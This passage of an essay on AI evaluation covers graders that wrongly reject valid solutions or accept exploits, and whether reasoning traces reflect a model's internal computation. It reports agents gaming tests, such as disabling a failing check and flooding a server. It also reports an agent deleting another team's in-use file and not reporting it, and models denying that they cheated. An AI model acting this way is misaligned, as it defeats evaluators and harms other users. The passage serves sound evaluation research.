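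Testing can replace the argument for a program this small. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties. A program that only compares and moves the numbers does the same thing to all triples with the same order, so if it gets all 13 cases right, it is correct for every triple.

Some of AlphaDev's programs changed more than one instruction. The human benchmark for sorting up to four numbers checks how many numbers there are and calls a separate routine for each length. When there are more than two, AlphaDev's program sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it in the correct position. It uses 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the benchmark. After review, the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

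Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that they had proved by exhaustive search that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023) published programs with 14 and 15 instructions in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The 14-instruction program uses a loop, but the 15-instruction one has no branches, so it contradicts the claim even if the claim covered only programs without branches. The exhaustive search may have followed the same rules as AlphaDev, which could read each memory location only once. That would have excluded Neri's 14-instruction program, which reads the third number from memory repeatedly.

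### A proof by an overlooked route

A more recent case comes from number theory. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as with the primes. In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set *A* is at least *x*, then

Σ 1/(*a* log *a*) ≤ 1 + *o*(1),

where the sum covers every *a* in *A*, and *o*(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Before 2026, mathematicians had brought the limit down only to about 1.399. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then proved the conjecture, which is number 1196 in a catalogue of Erdős's problems.

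Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method that the model's output suggested. Start from a number *n* and repeatedly divide it by a randomly chosen factor *q*, with probability

Λ(*q*)/log *n*.

Here Λ(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. For example, the possible divisions from 12 are by 2, 3 and 4, with probabilities log 2/log 12, log 3/log 12 and log 2/log 12, or about 28, 44 and 28 per cent. The probabilities always add up to 1.

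Each number in the resulting chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. The probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof arranges the chains so that the probability of passing through each large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*) or higher, which gives the conjectured limit.

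Earlier work had implicitly used a different chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12, this chain can only go to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues write that the new method seems to have been overlooked since Erdős's 1935 paper. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, had proved the previous best limit. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability, while GPT kept the original terms and still arrived at an implicit link with probability.

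An inspector who expected the familiar chain would have found a mismatch at the start of the argument. But a proof can be correct without resembling earlier ones, and a reader can check whether each line follows from the ones before. Math Inc. also translated a version of the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same method gave a short new proof of another Erdős conjecture, which Lichtman had already proved by other means.

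### What a mismatch refutes

In all these cases, a difference from the reference trace means that the system does not follow the intended algorithm, but it may still be correct. A single mismatch on a valid input rules out action agreement, and therefore procedural agreement.

A mismatch still matters because it can make a wrong solution more likely, as with the wandering memory head. It also removes the simplest argument for correctness, that the controller does what a correct teacher would do. The inspector then needs another argument, such as the one about memory in the addition task, or the complete set of cases for three numbers. Researchers who use AI to search for algorithms already work this way. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026) describes using a learned model to propose candidates and exact checks to test whether they work. For agents on benchmarks, the grader has to do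 this checking, and graders sometimes mark valid work as wrong.

All of this assumes that the inspector can define a correct result without describing how to reach it. For some tasks that is impossible, because the reference procedure is the only specification and any departure from it is incorrect. A teacher who asks a pupil to practise long division wants the steps of long division, and a pupil who gets the answer by another method hasn't done the exercise. In the column-addition test by Barman and his co-authors, a correct sum with faulty states was also a failure at the task they had set.

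Many practical tasks fall between these extremes. Leike and colleagues observe that users often understand what they want only implicitly. Their proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to demonstrate the right behaviour. Where this is true, a user can accept an unfamiliar method because its result is plainly good. Leike and colleagues concede that it isn't always true, for instance when the outcome is just a yes or no, although asking for an explanation can help.

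Even sorting can have requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose a shop has listed its orders by time of arrival and now wants to sort them by customer. Insertion sort moves an order only past orders from customers who belong later in the list, so each customer's orders stay in order of arrival. A controller that swaps distant items, as the one in *AlgoPilot* did, may scramble that sequence. The result satisfies the specification "sort by customer", but the shop may have relied on the arrival order without asking for it. The trace can't show whether this is an error, so someone has to ask the shop whether the arrival order matters and add it to the specification if it does.

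## How evaluators reject valid strategies and accept bad ones

An inspector can ask a shop whether the order of arrival matters, but tests that compare language-model agents rarely allow such questions. Their designers decide in advance what counts as success, and a program or another language model applies that rule to thousands of runs. A rule that is too strict rejects correct solutions (false rejection), and one that is too loose accepts wrong solutions or exploits (false acceptance).

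### Checks that are too strict

An evaluator who accepts only one reference trace will reject every other correct route. Zaremba and colleagues, for example, found three ways of adding, and such an evaluator would reject two of them. The reference can also be wrong. In some of the faulty τ-Bench tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found, an agent could fail by obeying the airline's policy.

Some graders look for particular tool calls instead of a whole trace. Anthropic found this too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Its guide includes an invented task in which an agent repairs a login system that accepts empty passwords. To show the range of possible checks, the example requires the agent to use one tool to read a file in the authentication folder, another to edit a file and a third to run the tests. An agent that read the file through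 the command line could make the same repair and fail. If a task needs three independent look-ups, a grader that also requires a fixed order rejects five of the six valid orders. Anthropic usually prefers to grade the result, though it gives no figures for how often checks on tool calls fail valid work.

A grader that checks only the result can still reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95 per cent. The new software may also have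 helped the model do better work, so false rejections may explain only part of the increase.

### Requirements that nobody stated

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a description of a real bug in an open-source program and runs hidden tests on its fix. The tests come from the fix that the program's developers made, so they may check details specific to that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

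| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these faults | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the agent has to make pylint show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behavior. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

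OpenAI audited problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the total. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

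Some models passed faulty problems, apparently because they had memorized the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The same test could therefore reject a model that worked from the description and accept one that had been trained on the solution.

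OpenAI recommended that developers use a different test, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation after finding faults in roughly 30 per cent of that test's tasks too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Anthropic describes two similar faults elsewhere. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. In some tasks from the evaluation group METR, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so agents that followed the instructions and stopped at the target failed.

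### Reviewers who don't recognise a method

A reviewer who reads the whole trace can accept a method that a fixed test would reject, but can also mistake an unfamiliar method for cheating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had this problem when it used language models to search its test logs. Some logs came from "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which an agent has to find a secret string in a vulnerable computer system. These puzzles hide the string in many ways, so a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut.

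According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewing models wrongly flagged legitimate solutions as unintended. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them a description of the intended solution, although CAISI doesn't publish the error rates.

The same description can also cause false rejections. CAISI suggests evaluators can start by having reviewers flag every successful solution that differs from the expected one. This works well as a first search because people then check the flagged solutions, but as a final grading rule it would reject every unexpected correct solution.

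CAISI also reduces the influence of any single reviewer. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each log and rate their confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10. The published results count only cases that average at least 5. If one reviewer gives 9 and the others give 2 and 3, the average is about 4.7, so the case doesn't count. This protects an agent whose method looks strange to one reviewer, but it can also discard a correct accusation if only one reviewer notices the cheat.

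### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The required form of an answer can also exclude a valid way of solving a task. This became one of the main issues in a dispute about reasoning models, language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could vary.

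Two of the puzzles dominated the discussion:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

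The researchers collected 25 attempts for each model at each puzzle size. The model had to give its solution as a list of moves, which a simulator ran one at a time until it reached an illegal move or the end of the list. The simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, not only the shortest, so it did not reject valid solutions for differing from a reference trace.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the solution procedure and asked them only to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

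Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the faults lay mainly in the test. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the researchers had tested such cases anyway. A model that correctly answered that there was no solution would have scored zero.

A revised version of the Apple paper excludes these cases. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any solvable puzzle that used a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models failed with three pairs.

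Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but these have a simple solution. Two pairs cross together and one pair rows back, so everyone stays with their own partner, and repeating this brings all 100 pairs over in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most difficulty with five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

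Lawsen's other main objection concerned the length of the answers. Some models had stated that they were cutting a list short to save space, and an automatic grader would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle. Using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full lists compare with the limit of 64,000 tokens as follows:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens for the list | Fits within 64,000 tokens? |
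|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with about 23,000 left for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

A full answer for 13 or more disks exceeds the output limit, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those puzzles. But the limit cannot explain why models failed with eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early.

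The move lists provide a check on this explanation. A list that a model has deliberately cut short contains only legal moves up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models had made a mistake whether or not they later cut the list short.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the effect of length in another way, by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. An inspector who checked only whether each move was legal would have found nothing wrong with those runs.

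Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. A correct program is a valid answer if the aim is to find out whether a model can solve the puzzle, and a grader that requires 32,767 written moves will wrongly reject it. But the program doesn't show whether the model can carry out a long procedure step by step without a mistake, which is what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to study. They also note that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

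The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the Apple paper's. The models could state a correct procedure for Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably follow it for hundreds of moves. Compounding errors may explain even the sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with a constant probability *p*, it completes *m* moves with probability *p*ᵐ. Each extra disk roughly doubles *m*, which roughly squares the success rate.

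DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its eight-disk puzzles and none of its nine-disk puzzles. If its error rate per move were constant, it would solve about 3.3 per cent of nine-disk puzzles, and there would be about a 43 per cent chance that all 25 attempts failed. A constant rate doesn't explain, however, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

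*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that errors accumulate. It uses ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a model can't rely on a memorised solution, and asks for a growing number of opening moves. Accuracy collapses as before, in a pattern that fits small random errors adding up. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the strategy and makes them write both the move and the resulting position at each step. A reader can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or got the disks' positions wrong.

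The move list is also more reliable than the model's report of success. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, in which the moves were correct up to move 22 and illegal at move 23. The model continued, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had arrived. The shortest solution takes 127 moves, so a reader could reject the answer from its length alone.

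*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (late 2025) describes a system built from language models that went much further. The system splits the work into small steps and completed more than a million of them without a mistake, enough for 20 disks. A model working through the same 1,048,575 moves alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

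Single models still had trouble with long written solutions in early 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance collapsed sharply when models, including GPT-5 Pro, were tested on nine kinds of puzzle. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may manage longer sequences unaided.

### Mistaking an exploit for ingenuity

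Move 37 was surprising and sound, but an exploit can be just as surprising and can also require skill. An evaluator who is impressed by a solution therefore still has to check whether it did the task.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition concerns whether the score is valid. If agents can pass a test without the ability it is supposed to measure, the score is weak evidence of that ability, and the test penalises models that do the task as intended.

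One of CAISI's examples comes from CVE-Bench, where an agent is meant to attack a server through a particular known weakness. The grader checks only whether the attack had the required effect, such as making the server stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server by sending it endless random data. This doesn't show whether GPT-4o could use the weakness, though it might satisfy someone who only wanted the server offline. The model broke no stated rule, because CAISI's instructions had not said that the agent must use the weakness. CAISI has since added that requirement to the instructions.

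In another case, o4-mini had to repair a fault that made a program fail an internal check and stop. It disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. A real repair would get the same score, but a person reading the log could see the difference immediately.

Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's tests. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault, and o3 passed two by looking up a newer version of the program. On the 40 Cybench puzzles, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 taking the answer from the internet and one of o3 doing so. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI searched the logs of 14 models for attempts to guess the secret string in a Cybench puzzle. Every model tried this on at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. These attempts appear in the traces but don't affect the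 scores.

Cheating can be far more frequent in other settings. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the share ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

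Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An evaluator who measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

Small differences in these rates, such as the one between 0.8 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 per cent, mean little. The tests repeated each version of a scenario five times, so a rate of 0.8 per cent may represent only a handful of runs. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

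### Why base rates matter

A large difference in cheating rates changes the meaning of a reviewer's suspicion. Suppose that a reviewer flags 90 per cent of the runs in which an agent cheated and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the honest ones. These two figures are invented, but the cheating rates are the lowest and highest from the Gray Swan tests. For 1,000 runs of each model, the expected results are:

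| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 8 | 628 |
| Cheating runs that the reviewer flags | 7 | 565 |
| Honest runs | 992 | 372 |
| Honest runs that the reviewer flags | 50 | 19 |
| Share of flagged runs that are honest | 87% | 3% |

The same reviewer is usually wrong when it flags a run by GPT-6.2 Astra for cheating and almost always right when it flags one by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among the runs it does not flag, about 15 per cent of those by Gemini 3.8 Flash would still contain cheating, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of those by GPT-6.2 Astra.

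An evaluator therefore needs a base rate from a setting similar to the one at hand. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that their behaviour depended heavily on what they had seen other agents do. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated. A low rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for the same agents in a team.

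### Better service or a loophole?

In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer. Anthropic reports that the model failed the test as written but "actually came up with a better solution for the user", which makes the case hard to classify.

The verdict depends on the policy, which Anthropic's guide doesn't describe. For example, an airline might forbid date changes on its cheapest tickets but let anyone cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. If a customer who booked this morning wants to fly a day later, an agent could refuse, or it could cancel the ticket and book a new one at today's price. Rebooking is better for the customer and breaks no written rule.

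Whether it is also valid depends on the purpose of the rule, which a reader can't determine from the trace. The agent has respected the airline's intention if the rule was meant to avoid the work of altering tickets or to make customers pay the current price. But if the airline wanted to keep customers on the date they first chose and forgot about cancellations, the agent has found a gap in the policy.

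Leike and colleagues propose judging a solution by the user's intentions, but here the customer and the airline may want different things. The customer's satisfaction can't settle the matter, because the agent works for the airline. NIST's definition doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on what the test's designers intended. The solution undermines the test if they wanted to find out whether the agent would refuse, but they may not have thought of this solution, in which case the expected answer is too narrow.

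The practical test is to show the airline exactly what the agent did. If the airline would be happy for its staff to do the same for every customer, the solution is valid and the grader should accept it. If the airline would rewrite the policy to prevent that behavior, the agent used a loophole. The designers should change the task in either case, because two careful people could disagree about the correct answer under the existing policy.

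### When to reject an unfamiliar strategy

An evaluator can't always find out whether a strategy is valid before deciding. Let *q* be the probability that it is valid, *A* the cost of false acceptance and *R* the cost of false rejection. Accepting the strategy has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *qR*. The evaluator should therefore reject only if

(1 − *q*)*A* > *qR*,

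which is the same as *q* < *A*/(*A* + *R*).

On a benchmark that gives one point for each task, wrongly accepting a strategy distorts the score by one point, and so does wrongly rejecting one. The evaluator should therefore accept any strategy that is more likely than not to be valid. In the example with the invented reviewer, a flagged run by GPT-6.2 Astra has an 87 per cent chance of being honest, so the average error is 0.13 points if the evaluator accepts it and 0.87 if the evaluator rejects it. For a flagged run by Gemini 3.8 Flash, that chance, *q*, is 3 per cent, so the evaluator should reject it.

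Applying the base rates directly would give two identical runs different verdicts because different models produced them, which would be hard to defend in a public ranking. A benchmark can instead use them to decide how many flagged runs people should check, and then judge every checked run by the same standard.

The threshold is much higher when accepting a bad strategy is dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes an unfamiliar way to restart the cooling system of a chemical plant. If operators accept a bad procedure, the damage costs £10 million. If they reject a good one, they use the slower standard procedure and lose £10,000. They should accept the proposal only if *q* is above about 99.9 per cent. If the procedure is 99 per cent likely to be valid, accepting it has an expected cost of £100,000, while rejecting it has an expected cost of £9,900.

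The operators can also test the procedure in a simulator. A test that reliably showed whether the procedure is valid would be worth up to £9,900, the expected cost of the better choice without it. If the standard procedure had already failed and the plant was overheating, rejecting a valid proposal could cost as much as accepting a bad one.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *q*. An inspector who gives almost no weight to the possibility that an unexpected solution is correct will underestimate *q* and reject too many strategies, as with the wandering memory head. An inspector who is easily impressed will overestimate *q* and accept too many.

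### Reducing both kinds of error

Making a grader stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Some practices can reduce both, although the evidence for them comes mainly from evaluators' own experience, with few controlled comparisons.

CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up more information about the weakness, though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the source code and forbids detailed analyses of the weakness. CAISI reports that clearer instructions like this also reduced false accusations by its reviewing models. But some restrictions can block legitimate work. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, while in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites.

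Designers should also confirm that each task has a solution. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, which shows that the task is possible and that the graders work. This would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles. But a reference solution can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because it passes them by design. To find those, designers need a second correct solution that works differently. Anthropic also advises checking the task itself when a strong model makes many attempts and fails them all.

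Designers can use a task they know is impossible to detect cheating, because any agent that passes must have cheated. NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models passed by cheating in most cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits that the software can detect automatically, so it doesn't rely on human inspectors or language-model judges, which Efroni considers potentially unreliable. Agents' use of the planted exploits can be counted reliably, but an agent may also find an exploit that nobody planted.

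Evaluators can also use hidden tests. If an agent can see that a test uses the numbers 3 and 7, it can write code that works only for those numbers, and a hidden test with other values may catch this. CAISI suggests that such tests could help but doesn't measure their effect. Hidden tests must check only what the task description requires, or they will reject valid solutions, as hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

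Using several reviewers reduces individual mistakes but doesn't guarantee a sound test. Three experts independently reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem before release, yet OpenAI's later audit still found at least 82 faulty ones. The later reviewers had the advantage of being able to concentrate on problems that a strong model repeatedly failed. This suggests evaluators should review tasks again once they have traces from capable agents.

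Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

People need to read a sample of both passes and failures, because exploits that fooled the grader are recorded as passes and valid solutions it rejected are recorded as failures. OpenAI found false rejections by studying problems that a model kept failing, while CAISI found false acceptances by searching for successful runs with unintended solutions.

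When agents share their work, detecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. Vaid found that 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Evaluators who run agents in teams should therefore consider removing rejected cheats from the shared record, while keeping the traces for human inspectors.

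## Whether the trace reflects the computation inside

An evaluator who reads a log to check whether an agent cheated assumes that the log reflects how the agent reached its result. That assumption is safer for some kinds of trace than for others.

### Acted and written traces

In an acted trace, the output depends on the steps. When a ForwardReverse controller stores L on the memory tape to retrieve later, erasing that symbol would spoil the result. A written reasoning trace is less closely connected to the answer. A language model takes its own earlier text as input, so the text can influence the answer, but the answer need not follow from what the text means. In the column-addition test by Barman and his co-authors, Qwen3-32B gave 66 correct sums after writing out faulty steps.

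The log of a language-model agent contains both the agent's actions and what it writes about them. If the agent writes that it will check a file and then runs a command to open it, the command and its output are good evidence that the agent opened the file, but the written statement is much weaker evidence of why it did so.

Even with a trace of actions, a reader can be wrong about where the system keeps its information. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents trained to walk down a wide corridor and turn left or right at the end. A patch of grass or sand at the start indicated the correct side, but the agents could see only one tile around them, so they had to retain the cue somehow. Only one agent had an internal memory. Both chose the correct side at least 97 per cent of the time and usually walked along the side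 of the corridor where they would later turn.

The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end 99.6 per cent of the time. The other agent succeeded in 10.7 per cent of runs with one cue and 0.4 per cent with the other, because it stored the cue in its position in the corridor. Traces from undisturbed runs would hardly have distinguished the two agents.

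### Correct paths after faulty searches

A written trace is harder to test when it is in ordinary language, because there is no agreed standard for correct reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training language models to write out the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet examined. At each step, it examines the place with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal, then adds that place's neighbours to the list. It stops when it examines the goal.

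The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, the record of an A* search and the resulting path. The record had one entry for every cell that A* added to its list or examined, giving the cell's coordinates and its two distances.

A separate program checked the models' traces by replaying them. It rejected a trace if the model:

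- wrote an entry the program couldn't interpret;
- entered a wall, or added a cell that wasn't next to the one it had just examined;
- examined a cell that wasn't on the list, or returned to one it had already examined;
- never reached the goal, or gave a path that differed from the one its search implied.

None of these rules requires the model to examine the most promising cell first, so the checker seems to allow searches that examine cells in a different order from A*. This makes it less likely to reject a sound search merely because it is unfamiliar.

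Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on mazes without loops and another on grids with randomly placed walls. For comparison, they trained further models on "swapped" data, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record from a different maze. A path counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct paths, A* traces | Share of those with a valid trace | Correct paths, swapped traces |
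|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | No loops | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

A correct path usually came with a valid trace, but the model trained on random walls wrote an invalid trace before almost a fifth of its correct paths. Valid traces accompanied correct paths less often on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens wrote valid traces for 87.9 per cent of its correct paths on new mazes in that range. On mazes where A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that figure fell to 51.8 per cent, and the share of paths that were correct fell from 67.8 to 16.2 per cent.

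These percentages partly reflect a strict standard, since one wrong entry makes the whole trace invalid. An entry takes about five tokens, so a search of 4,250 tokens has roughly 850 entries. If errors were independent, one mistake in about 1,300 entries would be enough to make 48 per cent of such traces invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to check whole traces, where earlier work had relied on partial or qualitative measures. The strict standard doesn't explain the whole decline, though, because by the same rough calculation the model made only about one mistake in 3,500 entries on searches of the length it had trained on.

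The swapped models present a more serious problem for reading reasoning traces. Their traces were well-formed searches unrelated to the maze the model was given, and none was valid. Yet these models did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and often much better. The traces still helped in some way, because a model trained on loop-free mazes with paths alone solved only 10.0 per cent of them. Writing a trace may help by giving the model more computation before it answers, much as pacing does for the Sokoban network. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

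The result shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose apparent meaning is irrelevant, but not that the models trained on correct traces ignored what they wrote. Testing that would require altering a trace partway through and seeing whether the path changed. In another of the paper's experiments, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small proportion of the traces, then recovered as the proportion approached 100 per cent. The initial fall hints that the models had been making some use of correct traces, although a mixture of matching and mismatched examples may simply be harder to learn from.

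Further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. For the model trained on random walls, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The model trained on loop-free mazes showed no such decline. Developers of reasoning models use similar training, so a better score does not guarantee more trustworthy reasoning.

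Trace length was also an unreliable sign of how much work a problem needed. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on loop-free mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

Small models trained on mazes may not resemble large models that reason in English. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters and report largely consistent results, but they acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes the comparison less controlled. They argue that intermediate text need not be meaningful, though they don't rule out that it can be. They also argue that people should not rely on it for safety monitoring without evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

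Work on opaque serial depth gives reason for more optimism, because a computation too long for a model to do internally has to pass through the text. Even then, the words might carry information that differs from their ordinary meaning.

### Networks that stop matching the algorithm

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, found a similar mismatch in networks that don't write text at all. They studied graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for every node of a graph and repeatedly update it using information from neighbouring nodes. The networks learned three algorithms:

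- **Breadth-first search** visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then all their neighbours, and so on.
- **Bellman–Ford** finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating the best distance known for each node.
- **Depth-first search** follows one route as far as it can, then backs up and tries another.

The training data came from the CLRS benchmark and included the intermediate states of each algorithm. At every step, an extra part of the network, called a decoder, had to predict the algorithm's current state from the network's internal numbers. An inspector can compare these predictions with the reference trace.

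On graphs larger than those in training, the networks averaged 94.8 per cent accuracy for breadth-first search and 86.6 per cent for Bellman–Ford, but only 11.8 per cent for depth-first search. Even where the final answers were good, the predicted states matched the algorithm only in the early steps. Saldyt and Kambhampati call a network effective if it gets the right answers and faithful if its internal mechanism resembles the real algorithm. By these definitions, the networks for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford were effective but not faithful.

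A network might fail to follow an algorithm because its design can't represent it. Saldyt and Kambhampati ruled this out for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford by calculating suitable parameters directly, without training. They needed only about 500. They then compared how the trained and constructed networks directed information between nodes. The trained networks resembled the constructed ones slightly at first and then diverged.

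The intermediate states also seem to have contributed little to learning. Networks trained without them averaged 98.7 per cent on breadth-first search and 90.1 per cent on Bellman–Ford, doing at least as well as those trained with them.

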